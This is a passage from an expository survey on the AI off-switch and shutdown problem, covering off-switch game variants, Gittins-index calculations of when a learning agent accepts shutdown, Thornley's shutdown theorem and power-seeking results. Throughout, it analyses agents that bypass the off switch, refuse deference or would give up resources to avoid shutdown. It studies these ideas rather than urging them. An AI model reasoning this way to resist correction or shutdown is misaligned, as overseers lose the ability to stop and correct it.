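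Neth points out that Rob's refusal is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers listening but not deferring, because deferring removes the option of booking after a no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning behind Theorem 1 exactly analogous to Good's, but the analogy holds only if the overseer makes no mistakes. Rob would never want to overrule an overseer like that, so he loses nothing by giving up the power to overrule.

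The binding also adds very little in this game. If Alice errs less than 1.2 percent of the time, Rob is willing to be bound, but would have followed her answer anyway. If she errs more often, Rob would want to overrule a no, and so refuses to be bound. An overseer mostly wants an off switch for an agent that is confident and wrong, but the off-switch game gives that agent the weakest incentive to defer. In another case, which Neth borrows from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubts that it can read people's preferences correctly, it will go ahead without asking.

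Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore people who are probably mistaken, as long as Rob started from a reasonable belief. But ensuring a reasonable starting belief may be as hard as specifying the right reward, which is the difficulty the off-switch game was meant to avoid.

### How obedient an agent should be

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what people give up when a robot always obeys. In each round of the model, a human who knows their own preferences orders the robot to take some action. The robot infers the preferences from all the orders so far, and either follows the latest order or does something it thinks the human would like better. Its obedience is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects compared with following every order.

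"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot never has a negative autonomy advantage, and that it obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order is the best action under any preferences that fit the orders so far, so the robot can't improve on it. If the human makes mistakes, the robot may be able to tell from earlier orders that the latest one is a mistake.

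In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot's advantage grew and its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. More erratic humans eventually had more to gain from a disobedient robot, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

These results assume that the robot has the right model of what people care about. When Milli and colleagues left out some features that mattered to the human, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They suggest that the robot obey at first while it checks its model. With a suitable method of inference and the right features, a robot that estimates the human's preferences from a single order should nearly always conclude that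 it should follow that order. If it often concludes otherwise, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

The robot in this model receives an order every round whatever it does, so unlike the agent in the running example, it never has to disobey to learn.

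### Where the agent's belief comes from

The original game starts with the agent already holding a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the human sends the robot choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, the options are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these choices, then tries a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets the human decide.

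The results match those of the original game. If the human is rational, deferring is always among the best options. If the human sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, while an uncertain one may, depending on the balance in Theorem 2. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they calculated it only approximately.

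If asking has a downside, uncertainty justifies deferring only when the gain outweighs that downside, and a robot that is certain of the human's tastes will not ask even a rational human. In a companion paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) identify another source of apparent error. A person forced to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. This looks like noise to the robot and weakens the case for deferring, although the person has made no mistake. Companies that train language models on people's preferences usually collect forced choices of this kind.

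### When the agent knows something the overseer does not

So far the overseer has known everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

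| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user must decide from the version number alone. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the user approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can achieve. An assistant that shares all of a rational user's goals will therefore sometimes bypass the off switch.

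When the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss. The agent never needs to defer when it knows everything relevant that the overseer knows. For situations where each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues found a case in which the agent does not defer more as the overseer learns more.

In this second example, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant always to defer and the user to approve only on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A at once and defer only on type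 B, which the user stops on 1.0 and allows on 1.1 and 2.0. This raises the average to 4/3. Always deferring would average only 7/6, because a user who can't tell the types apart would also stop type A on 1.0. Giving the user more information therefore makes both better off, but the assistant defers less.

Part of the explanation is that a user who knows the assistant asks only about type B can infer the type from being asked. If the assistant could report everything it knew, it could always defer without loss, but Garber and colleagues show that a limited increase in what it can report may make it defer less. They also warn against being reassured by the higher payoffs, because the payoffs may leave out some of what people want. If they do, an agent that bypasses the switch to maximise them is a cause for concern.

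An agent may also fail to ask because the overseer would trust it too much. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Taking an item from the shelf would topple the stack, at a loss of 840 to the operator. If the bracket were sound, taking the item would gain 430. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so they would expect a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and approve if asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without preventing the loss, so the robot, which in this model can only proceed or ask, proceeds and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop it, and the loss avoided would outweigh the 100 lost by asking.

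### Only one decision

The off-switch game ends once the action has gone ahead or the overseer has stopped it. Garber and colleagues also model a single round. Tong explains that exact solutions are hard to find when the situation carries over between rounds, because a question to the overseer then affects later states, beliefs and chances of correction. Tong does analyse repeated rounds, but in that model switching the robot off stops it for only one round.

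When the agent makes only one decision, its total payoff from being switched off is 0. The agent loses no benefit from learning, because there is no later period in which it could use what it would have learned by acting.

Suppose the overseer in the running example errs 20 percent of the time, with good and bad machines alike. If the machine can run for only one period, deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, and the agent defers. An order to stop cuts the odds that the machine is good from 9:1 to 2.25:1, a probability of about 0.69. Running it for the period would then lose 2.4 on average, so the agent would accept the order even if it were free to ignore it. Now suppose the agent can run the machine for as long as it likes, with a discount factor of 0.9, and can stop after a bad first period. After the same order, a trial is worth 0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 10, or about 3.8, so the agent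 would rather continue.

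## The Gittins index as the price of stopping

An agent that can run a machine for many periods gives up more by stopping than one that can run it only once. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins introduced in the 1970s, expresses what the agent gives up as a constant payoff per period, so the agent can compare it with the payoff it assigns to shutdown.

### One uncertain activity against a constant payoff

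In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several activities and learns how good each one is only by doing it. In *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, Weber (2013) lets the agent either continue an activity, which yields a reward and may change the activity's state, or freeze it, which yields nothing and leaves the state unchanged. For a learning agent, the state is its belief about the activity. Economists and statisticians have used such models to study firms that set prices without knowing the demand for their product and to design clinical trials.

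Mathematicians long thought the problem hopeless. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) recount that a well-known researcher was asked what he would say if someone had solved it. He replied that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved. Gittins solved it by breaking it into smaller problems, each a choice between one uncertain activity and a constant payoff. An agent that must choose between running its machine and shutting down for good faces this smaller problem.

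### Two definitions of the same number

The mathematician Peter Whittle defined the index by adding a retirement option. At any time, the agent may give up the activity and collect a constant payoff c in every period from then on. If c is very low, the agent runs the activity, and if c is very high, it retires at once. The Gittins index is the value of c at which the agent is indifferent between retiring now and running the activity for at least one more period, with the option to retire later.

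*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński, 2026) sets Whittle's definition beside the other one, which uses stopping rules. A stopping rule is a plan for when to stop, based on what the agent has seen so far. Let g be the discount factor. For a given rule, let R be the expected discounted reward up to the stop, and let T be the expected discounted time up to the stop, where the first period counts as 1, the second as g, the third as g², and so on. The index is the largest value of R/T over all stopping rules that run the activity for at least one period.

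To see that the definitions agree, suppose the retirement payoff is c. Retiring now is worth c/(1 − g). An agent that follows a stopping rule and then retires collects R while it runs, and misses the retirement payoff during that time, which loses it cT. Its total is

R + c/(1 − g) − cT.

This exceeds the value of retiring now by R − cT. Running is therefore better than retiring if some stopping rule has R/T greater than c, and worse if every rule has R/T less than c. The agent is indifferent when c equals the largest R/T. Makowski and colleagues also describe the index as a price, since it is the highest fee per period the agent would pay to continue.

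Permanent shutdown is a form of retirement, so the agent should accept it exactly when the shutdown payoff per period is at least the index. If the two are equal, the agent is indifferent. A total payoff of S is equivalent to (1 − g)S per period, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a shutdown payoff of 5 is equivalent to 0.5 per period. In the running example, the shutdown payoff is 0, so the agent accepts only if the index is 0 or less.

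*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that an agent that maximises expected discounted reward resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing is worth strictly more than shutting down at its current belief. This is close to restating the definition of maximising. The index also gives the minimum shutdown payoff the agent would accept.

### The index of the running example

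If the agent in the running example always stops after one period, R/T is −0.1. If it never stops, R is −1 and T is 10, so the ratio is again −0.1. The best rule is to stop after the first period only if the machine is bad, which gives R = 8, as before, and T = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. The index is 8/9.1, or about 0.88.

More generally, let p be the probability that the machine is good and L the loss per period if it is bad. The same rule gives

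R = p/(1 − g) − (1 − p)L

T = p/(1 − g) + (1 − p).

Multiplying both by (1 − g) and dividing gives the index:

m = [p − (1 − p)L(1 − g)] / [1 − (1 − p)g].

The learning premium is the index minus the next period's expected reward, p − (1 − p)L. The table shows both for p = 0.9 and L = 10.

| Discount factor | Expected reward of the next period | Gittins index | Learning premium |
|---|---|---|---|
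| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

Only the completely myopic agent in the first row accepts shutdown at a payoff of 0. As the discount factor approaches 1, the index approaches 1, which is what a machine known to be good earns. A very patient agent expects to run a good machine for so long that one bad period hardly lowers the average payoff.

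Subtracting the expected reward from m gives a formula for the learning premium:

g × p(1 − p)(1 + L) / [1 − (1 − p)g].

The premium is zero if the agent ignores the future (g = 0) or is certain about the machine (p is 0 or 1). Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a version in which a bad option gives no reward instead of causing a loss. L is then 0, and m becomes p/(1 − g + gp), the index they derive. They call this index minus the expected reward the value of information.

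An index of 0.88 per period is equivalent to a total of about 8.8, but the agent in the running example loses only 8 if it is shut down. The loss of 8 assumes that the agent gets nothing when it stops, now or later. The 8.8 is the retirement payment at which the agent would stop at once if the same payment remained available later. An agent that runs the machine and finds it bad can then still collect the payment one period late, which makes running more attractive and raises the payment needed to make it stop. If the payment were available only now, anything above 8 would be enough. When the shutdown payoff is 0, both figures lead to the same decision, because the index is positive exactly when running is worth more than 0.

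### When the agent learns gradually

One period seldom reveals how good a machine is. Suppose instead that the machine succeeds in each period with a fixed but unknown probability, and that the agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A success pays 1 and a failure pays 0. The agent's initial belief is equivalent to having already seen one success in two trials. If a is the number of successes and n the number of trials, both including the imaginary ones, the agent expects the next trial to succeed with probability a/n.

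Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index from the value of running the machine compared with retiring on a payoff of c per period:

V(a, n) = max{0, a/n − c + g[(a/n) V(a + 1, n + 1) + (1 − a/n) V(a, n + 1)]}.

The 0 is the value of retiring now. The other expression is the expected gain or loss in the next period, plus the discounted value of the position that follows a success or a failure. The index is the smallest c for which V is 0. To find it, one repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it, solving the recursion at the midpoint each time to determine which half to keep. Fourteen steps narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.0001.

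The recursion never ends, so Edwards cuts it off after a fixed number of further trials and assumes that the agent learns nothing afterward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cutoff at 20 trials gives an error of about 0.008 for the uniform belief, and a cutoff at 60 gives an error of 0.0001. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a cutoff at 200 trials leaves an error of nearly 0.006, because later learning matters more. The calculation is still practical, since Edwards computed the indices of 5,151 beliefs in just over four minutes on an ordinary processor.

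Tables in the standard textbook by Gittins, Kevin Glazebrook and Richard Weber give the index of the uniform belief as 0.559, 0.703 and 0.870 for discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The expected reward of the next trial is 0.5, so the learning premiums are about 0.06, 0.20 and 0.37.

Simple calculations give lower and upper limits for the middle figure. An agent that runs the machine until its first failure gets past t trials with probability 1/(t + 1). Then T = 1 + g/2 + g²/3 + … and R = 1/2 + g/3 + g²/4 + …, which come to 2.56 and 1.73 when g is 0.9. R/T is 0.68, and the index can't be lower. For an upper limit, Edwards suggests pretending that the first trial reveals the true success rate, which gives 0.76. Real trials are less informative, so the index lies between 0.68 and 0.76.

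The same figure determines when such an agent would accept shutdown for a payoff of 0. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure loses 2, so the expected reward of the next period is −0.5. The index is 3 × 0.703 − 2, or about 0.11, so the agent keeps running. If a failure loses 3, the index falls to about −0.19 and the agent accepts shutdown. The agent is indifferent at a loss of about 2.4. If the machine were instead equally likely to succeed always or fail always, one period would reveal which, and the agent would keep running with a loss of up to 10. An agent that learns slowly accepts shutdown more readily because it has to go through more failures to find out the same thing.

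### Why simpler calculations go wrong

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a version of the problem in which an agent pays a fee to open each box, may stop at any time, and keeps only one of the prizes it finds. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the agent already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for a fee of 1 each. Box 1 contains a prize of 14 with probability 1/2, Box 2 contains a prize of 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty.

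Opening either box is better than taking the 10 immediately, because the agent can still take the 10 if the box is empty. Opening box 1 and then taking the better prize is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 11, and doing the same with box 2 is worth 10.6. An agent that looked only at the average value of each box after the fee, 6 for box 1 and 2.6 for box 2, would wrongly stop. It would be ignoring the option to stop later, as an agent in the running example does if it assumes it must run the machine forever.

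An agent that looks one step ahead avoids this mistake but makes another. It opens box 1 first because it calculates only how much it would gain by opening one more box and then stopping. This leaves out the fact that the agent will want to open the other box if the first is empty. When that is included, starting with box 1 is worth 11.3 in total and starting with box 2 is worth 11.4. If both boxes contain prizes, an agent that starts with box 2 leaves with 18 instead of 14, which outweighs the fees it is more likely to waste.

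The Gittins index of a box is the prize in hand that would make the agent indifferent between opening it and stopping. For box 1, the expected improvement on a prize of x is (14 − x)/2, which equals the fee of 1 when x is 12. For box 2, it is (18 − x)/5, which equals 1 when x is 13. The best plan is to open the box with the highest index, and to stop once the prize in hand is higher than the index of every unopened box. The agent has 10, so it opens box 2 first.

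In this example, looking one step ahead loses only 0.1, but Scully and Terenin cite cases where the loss is arbitrarily large. An agent that looks one step ahead still decides correctly whether to stop opening boxes, because opening a box gives a positive expected improvement exactly when the box's index exceeds the prize in hand. But when evidence accumulates over several trials, looking one step ahead can make an agent stop too soon.

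The machine that earns +1 for a success and loses 2 for a failure is such a case. The first trial has an expected loss of 0.5. If it succeeds, the agent expects the next trial to succeed with probability 2/3, so the expected reward of that trial is exactly 0. An agent that considers only what it could learn from one trial therefore sees no gain to offset the loss, and it accepts shutdown. But after two successes the expected reward is +0.25, and it rises with every further success. Running until the first failure is worth about 0.08 in total, and the best plan is worth somewhat more, so the agent has reason to continue even though no single observation would justify it.

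### Why the agent switches only once

An agent that chooses between an uncertain activity and a constant payoff switches from the activity to the payoff at most once. De Lara (2017) proves this in *Rationally Biased Learning* for a person who repeatedly has to either cross grass that may hide a snake or take a long detour. The person does not know how likely a snake is and can find out only by crossing. If they take the detour, they learn nothing, so their belief and the Gittins index of crossing stay the same, and the detour remains the better choice.

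De Lara also shows that the switch can come only after a bad outcome. A good outcome never lowers the index, so an agent willing to continue before a success is still willing after it. In the shutdown problem, an agent that rejects a shutdown payoff now will keep rejecting it until it sees a bad outcome or receives evidence from elsewhere, such as the shutdown command itself.

Because the agent never goes back, it can't correct a mistaken decision to stop. Suppose the machine with rewards of +1 and −2 in fact succeeds 90 percent of the time, so that running it would earn 0.7 per period on average. The first trial fails with probability 0.1. If it does, the agent gives the next trial only a 1/3 chance of success, and the index (on the scale where a success pays 1 and a failure 0) falls from 0.70 to 0.50. This is below the 2/3 needed to justify running, so the agent stops and never discovers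 that the machine was good.

De Lara calls the general result the Biased Learning Theorem. If the bad outcome is rare enough that an informed agent would always take the risk, a learning agent that stops has overestimated how likely that outcome is. Stopping was still the best choice given what the agent knew. Trying again would be worthwhile only if the expected gain from learning more exceeded the expected loss from further failures, and the index already takes that gain into account.

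### An agent with several projects

Gittins's theorem covers an agent that has several projects and can run one at a time. The agent calculates each project's index separately and always runs the project with the highest index. A constant payoff has an index equal to itself, so shutdown can be treated as one more project. The agent therefore accepts shutdown only if no other project has an index above the shutdown payoff per period.

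One direction is easy to prove. If some project has an index above the shutdown payoff c, the agent does better to run that project alone under its best stopping rule and then shut down than to shut down now. For the other direction, suppose that every index is at or below c and that the agent must pay c for each period in which it runs anything. No project, run alone, can earn more than its charges on average. Switching between projects only delays some of each project's later periods. The delay reduces the weight of those periods, which has the same effect on the expected total as a chance of stopping before they arrive. Since no stopping rule makes a profit on average, switching can't either.

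*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) proves the full theorem without the earlier method of exchanging the order of projects. It also proves that additional projects have diminishing returns, meaning that a project adds less value to a larger collection than to a smaller one within it.

Suppose the running example has a second machine, identical to the first but good or bad independently of it. If the first machine proves bad, the agent can try the second, which is worth 8. This raises the agent's expected total to 9 + 0.1 × (−10 + 0.9 × 8) = 8.72. A third machine adds only about 0.06. With an unlimited supply, the total would be about 8.79, or 0.88 per period, which is the index of a single machine. The price at which the agent would retire at once is therefore the same however many copies it has, although with more copies it loses slightly more if it is shut down without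 compensation.

*On the Optimal Reward Function of the Continuous Time Multiarmed Bandit Problem* describes a related result of Whittle's. If the agent can always retire on a lump sum, we can calculate the value of the whole collection from stopping problems that each involve one machine. In the running example, raising the lump sum by 1 raises the value of a single machine by 0.09, because the agent retires with probability 0.1 and one period late. With two machines, both must fail before the agent retires, so the increase is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081. At a lump sum of 8.79, the agent is indifferent to retiring, so the collection is also worth 8.79. Reducing the lump sum to 0 lowers that value by 8.79 × 0.0081 ≈ 0.07, which gives 8.72 again.

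An overseer who wants an agent to stop for good has to consider every project the agent could work on, because bad news about one may not be enough. Suppose an agent has projects with indices of 0.88, 0.30 and −0.20, and the shutdown payoff is 0. If the first project fails, the agent turns to the second. It accepts shutdown only after both projects' indices have fallen to 0 or below.

### Where the index stops applying

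For a single project and a constant shutdown payoff, the rule for accepting shutdown follows from the definition of the index. The theorem about several projects requires much more, and Scully and Terenin call it "rather fragile". It assumes that the agent maximises expected reward with a constant discount factor, so a fixed deadline or another form of discounting requires a different calculation. It also assumes that each project can proceed in only one way once the agent chooses it. If the agent can run a machine cautiously or at full speed, or take a box without opening it first, the problem is harder and index rules are generally only approximate.

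The index also depends on the agent's belief about the machine, and the theorem guarantees the best plan only relative to that belief. An agent that thinks its machine is good with probability 0.9 calculates an index of 0.88. If the evidence supports a probability of only 0.3, the correct index is about −1.08.

The Gittins index rule requires projects to stay unchanged while the agent leaves them alone. Projects that do change are called restless bandits, and Fryer and Harms (2017), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, explain that these generally have no optimal index rule. They identify an exception for activities that become more rewarding with practice and less rewarding with neglect, such as a student's schoolwork. With one such activity and one safe alternative, it is still best to try the activity first and switch at most once. Trying it early provides information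 sooner and prevents the decline that neglect would cause. Once the agent stops, the activity becomes less and less worth resuming. If a machine instead recovers while it is idle, the agent may want to rest it and return to it later, which a permanent shutdown would prevent.

New projects can also appear. Scully and Terenin note that always running the project with the highest index is no longer optimal if new projects arrive arbitrarily, though it remains optimal in some models with steady random arrivals. Even an agent with nothing worth doing now would rather wait than accept a permanent stop if it expects a good project next month.

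Independence between projects is the assumption most likely to fail for an agent that doubts its own abilities. If one project goes badly because the agent is incompetent, its other projects are probably worse than it thought. Evidence from one project can also make another worth keeping. Suppose the agent thinks its main machine is good with probability 0.4, so the machine's index is about −0.43. It also has a small test machine that always loses 0.1 per period, so that machine's index is −0.1. With a shutdown payoff of 0, the theorem implies that the agent should shut down at once. But if one period on the test machine reveals whether the main machine is good, the agent can lose 0.1 to find out and then run the main machine only if it is good. That plan is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.5, so the agent prefers to continue even though both indices are negative.

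## How the horizon changes the answer

In the running example, every agent expects −0.1 from the next period, but a myopic agent accepts shutdown and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 does not. The horizon determines how much use the agent expects to get from a good machine once it finds one.

### The odds at which the agent stops

As before, a good machine earns 1 per period, a bad one loses L, and one period reveals which it is. Let W be the total weight of all the periods in which a good machine would run, with the first period counting as 1. Trying the machine gains W if it is good and loses L if it is bad. If the machine is good with probability p, the trial is worth pW − (1 − p)L. The agent should accept shutdown when this value is 0 or less, which happens when the odds that the machine is good, p/(1 − p), are at most L/W.

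With a discount factor g and no deadline, W is 1/(1 − g), so the threshold is L(1 − g). If N undiscounted periods remain, W is N and the threshold is L/N. The table gives the threshold for L = 10.

| Horizon | W | Threshold odds | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Two undiscounted periods | 2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Ten undiscounted periods | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
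| Discount factor 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The agent in the running example has odds of 9 to 1, so it accepts shutdown only in the first row. With a second period it continues, because the trial is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. Without a deadline, it continues if its discount factor is above 0.1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would try a machine that it thought was almost ten times as likely to be bad as good, even though it would expect to lose about 9 in the next period.

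The horizon changes the answer only because the agent can use what it learns. For an agent that can't, a longer horizon multiplies the expected reward of one period but can't change its sign, so the agent's threshold is 10 at every horizon. At odds of 9 to 1, that agent always accepts shutdown.

Patience can also change the decision when there is nothing to learn, if a known loss now leads to a known gain later. A machine certain to lose 5 in its first period and earn 1 in every later period is worth running if the discount factor is above 5/6. The running example has no known early loss that leads to later gains, so its horizon matters only because the agent can learn.

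### A chance of being ended for other reasons

Suppose that after each period, something unrelated to the machine, such as a budget cut, permanently ends the agent with probability h. The agent survives to collect a reward t periods away with probability (1 − h)ᵗ, so the reward's weight falls from gᵗ to (g(1 − h))ᵗ. The risk therefore has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from g to g(1 − h). With g = 0.99 and h = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891 and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.09.

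The risk has this effect only if it threatens good machines. The agent itself stops a bad machine after one period, so an overseer who ends only bad machines doesn't shorten the agent's horizon.

Uncertainty about the risk also weakens the effect. Tannira and Bettencourt show that when an agent averages over several possible hazards, its discount rate falls with delay, as in the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists observe in people. Distant rewards matter mainly when the hazard turns out to be low. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, so its average is still 0.1. A good machine is then worth (100 + 4.8)/2, or about 52, instead of 9.2, and the threshold is only 0.19.

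An agent that can influence its risk of being ended anyway has a strong reason to reduce it. With g = 0.99 and h = 0.1, the agent in the running example values its machine at 7.3, compared with 89 if there were no such risk. Expecting to be ended anyway makes the agent more willing to accept a shutdown order today, but it would give up almost 82 to remove the risk.

### Deadlines

An agent with ten undiscounted periods left and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 start with the same threshold. Their thresholds differ later because the discounting agent always looks equally far ahead, while the other agent's deadline gets closer.

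The machine that succeeds at an unknown rate shows the effect most clearly when the agent starts out thinking every rate equally likely. A success earns 1. With one trial left, the agent will run the machine if a failure loses less than 1. With two trials left, it will run it if a failure loses less than 1.25, and with three, less than about 1.44. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, the limit was about 2.4. If a failure loses 1.3, the agent refuses shutdown with three trials left, but if it stands idle for one period, it will accept shutdown with two left, even though its belief has not changed.

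Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies the Gittins index for problems with a deadline. This index depends on the agent's belief and the number of rounds left, and it falls towards the expected reward of the next round as the deadline approaches. Bradt and colleagues showed in 1956 that it gives the best plan when the choice is between one uncertain activity and a known payoff.

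Lattimore also proves an upper bound on the learning premium when the rewards and the agent's belief both follow normal distributions. With m rounds left, the premium is at most √(2 log β) standard deviations of the belief, where β = m/(log m)^1.5, and it is close to this bound when m is large. The bound is about 2.1 standard deviations with 100 rounds left and 3.4 with 10,000. An overseer who shortens a very long horizon therefore gains little until the deadline is close.

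With several uncertain activities, running the one with the highest index is no longer always the best plan. Lattimore gives a counterexample with normally distributed rewards, and cites Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt's 1985 book for the point that the rule is always optimal only under geometric discounting, where the discount factor is constant.

In this example, the index rule starts with the wrong machine. An agent has two periods left and two machines, each equally likely to be good or bad. Running a machine for one period reveals which it is. Machine A earns 12 per period if good and loses 8 if bad, while machine B earns 8 if good and 1 if bad. The index of A is 8/1.5, or about 5.3, and the index of B is 8.5/1.5, or about 5.7, so the rule starts with B. The agent runs B again if it is good and otherwise tries A, for an expected 2, which gives an average total of 9.5. It would average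 10.25 by starting with A, then running A again if it is good and switching to B if it is bad.

Most of A's value comes from running it a second time if it proves good. Under geometric discounting, trying B first would delay all of A's periods and reduce their value by the same proportion. With a deadline, trying B first removes A's second period and leaves the risky first one.

The failure affects the order in which the agent runs its projects, but not whether it should accept shutdown for a payoff of 0. If the projects are independent, the earlier rule still holds, and the agent should accept only if none of them has a positive index.

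### What a patient agent will give up

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a theorem about patience that involves no learning at all. It compares four histories that share the same beginning:

- **Keep.** The agent gets some utility early and some later, and goes on running.
- **Invest.** The agent gets e less than in Keep early on, and ke more later.
- **Borrow.** The agent gets e more than in Keep early on, and le less later.
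- **Stop.** The history is the same as Keep until just before the later utility arrives, when someone presses the shutdown button.

An agent is patient about this trade if it prefers Invest to Keep and Keep to Borrow. Thornley proves that such an agent must either prefer Invest to Stop, which means it accepts a loss of e to keep running, or prefer Stop to Borrow, which means it gives up e to be shut down.

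The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two options, with ties allowed (Completeness), and that its rankings are consistent (Transitivity). Invest is better than Keep, and Keep is better than Borrow. So if Keep is at least as good as Stop, Invest is better than Stop, and if Stop is at least as good as Keep, Stop is better than Borrow. Completeness guarantees that at least one of these two cases holds. Thornley also assumes that a preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, and that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utilities at each step and the same time of shutdown (Pareto Indifference).

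The more patient the agent, the smaller k and l can be, so the agent will accept a larger e for a given later gain or loss. In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If a step with no facts is worth nothing to it, it will give up the 50 facts to postpone a shutdown that would have prevented it from finding the 101.

The theorem is about how an agent ranks whole histories and doesn't include an action that blocks a shutdown button, so Thornley concludes only that patient agents will often be willing to use resources to cause or prevent shutdown. Whether a particular agent does so depends on how many resources it would take.

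In the running example, the most the agent would give up to avoid immediate shutdown is 8 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 89 with a discount factor of 0.99. If it already knew the machine was good, the figures would be 10 and 100. If it knew the machine earned −0.1 in every period, it would give up nothing, however patient it was. Any agent with something to gain later would give up more to avoid shutdown if it were more patient, whether or not it had anything to learn. The chance to learn can give an agent something to gain later even when its next period looks bad.

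Thorstad objects to a companion theorem in which Thornley assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its button. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still prefer to drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes could prefer to keep running, but prefer to comply once someone asks it to stop. The objection also bears on the patience theorem, because under Pareto Indifference a wish to comply can matter only by changing the utilities or the time of shutdown. If complying adds enough utility, Stop becomes the better history and the theorem still holds, but the agent then gives something up in order to be shut down.

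### Agents that care only about the long-run average

An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future ignores any finite loss. In the running example, a loss of 10 in one period has no effect on that average, so the agent tries the machine unless it is certain that the machine is bad. This matches the threshold L(1 − g), which falls to 0 as g approaches 1.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, obtain a different result for an agent that knows its environment and its rewards, and so has nothing to learn. They ask how often avoiding shutdown is best when one reshuffles which states get which rewards in a reward function.

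Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the ten rewards all differ. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will settle in the state with the highest reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in one tenth of the possible ways to assign the rewards to the states, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues prove a general version that allows for randomness and for agents that cycle among several states. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, where losing leads to a single final state while staying alive leaves thousands of places to end up.

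A myopic agent has no such tendency, because it compares only the states one step away. If those are shutdown and one other state, half of the reshuffled reward functions give shutdown the higher reward, no matter how many states can be reached from the other one.

The general result applies to a discount factor of exactly 1, and Turner and colleagues leave values just below 1 for future work. They have other results for every discount factor, but these require symmetries that few environments have. They also warn that trained agents rarely behave optimally and that in many real tasks the agent can observe only part of its environment. This second limit applies to an agent that is unsure how good its machine is.

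Turner and colleagues' theorem covers many possible goals and, also unlike the running example, lets the reward for being shut down vary with the reshuffling. The running example sets that reward to 0, and the threshold formula covers many possible beliefs about a single goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes that counting reward functions can predict what an agent will do. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would send the agent to Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland's states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

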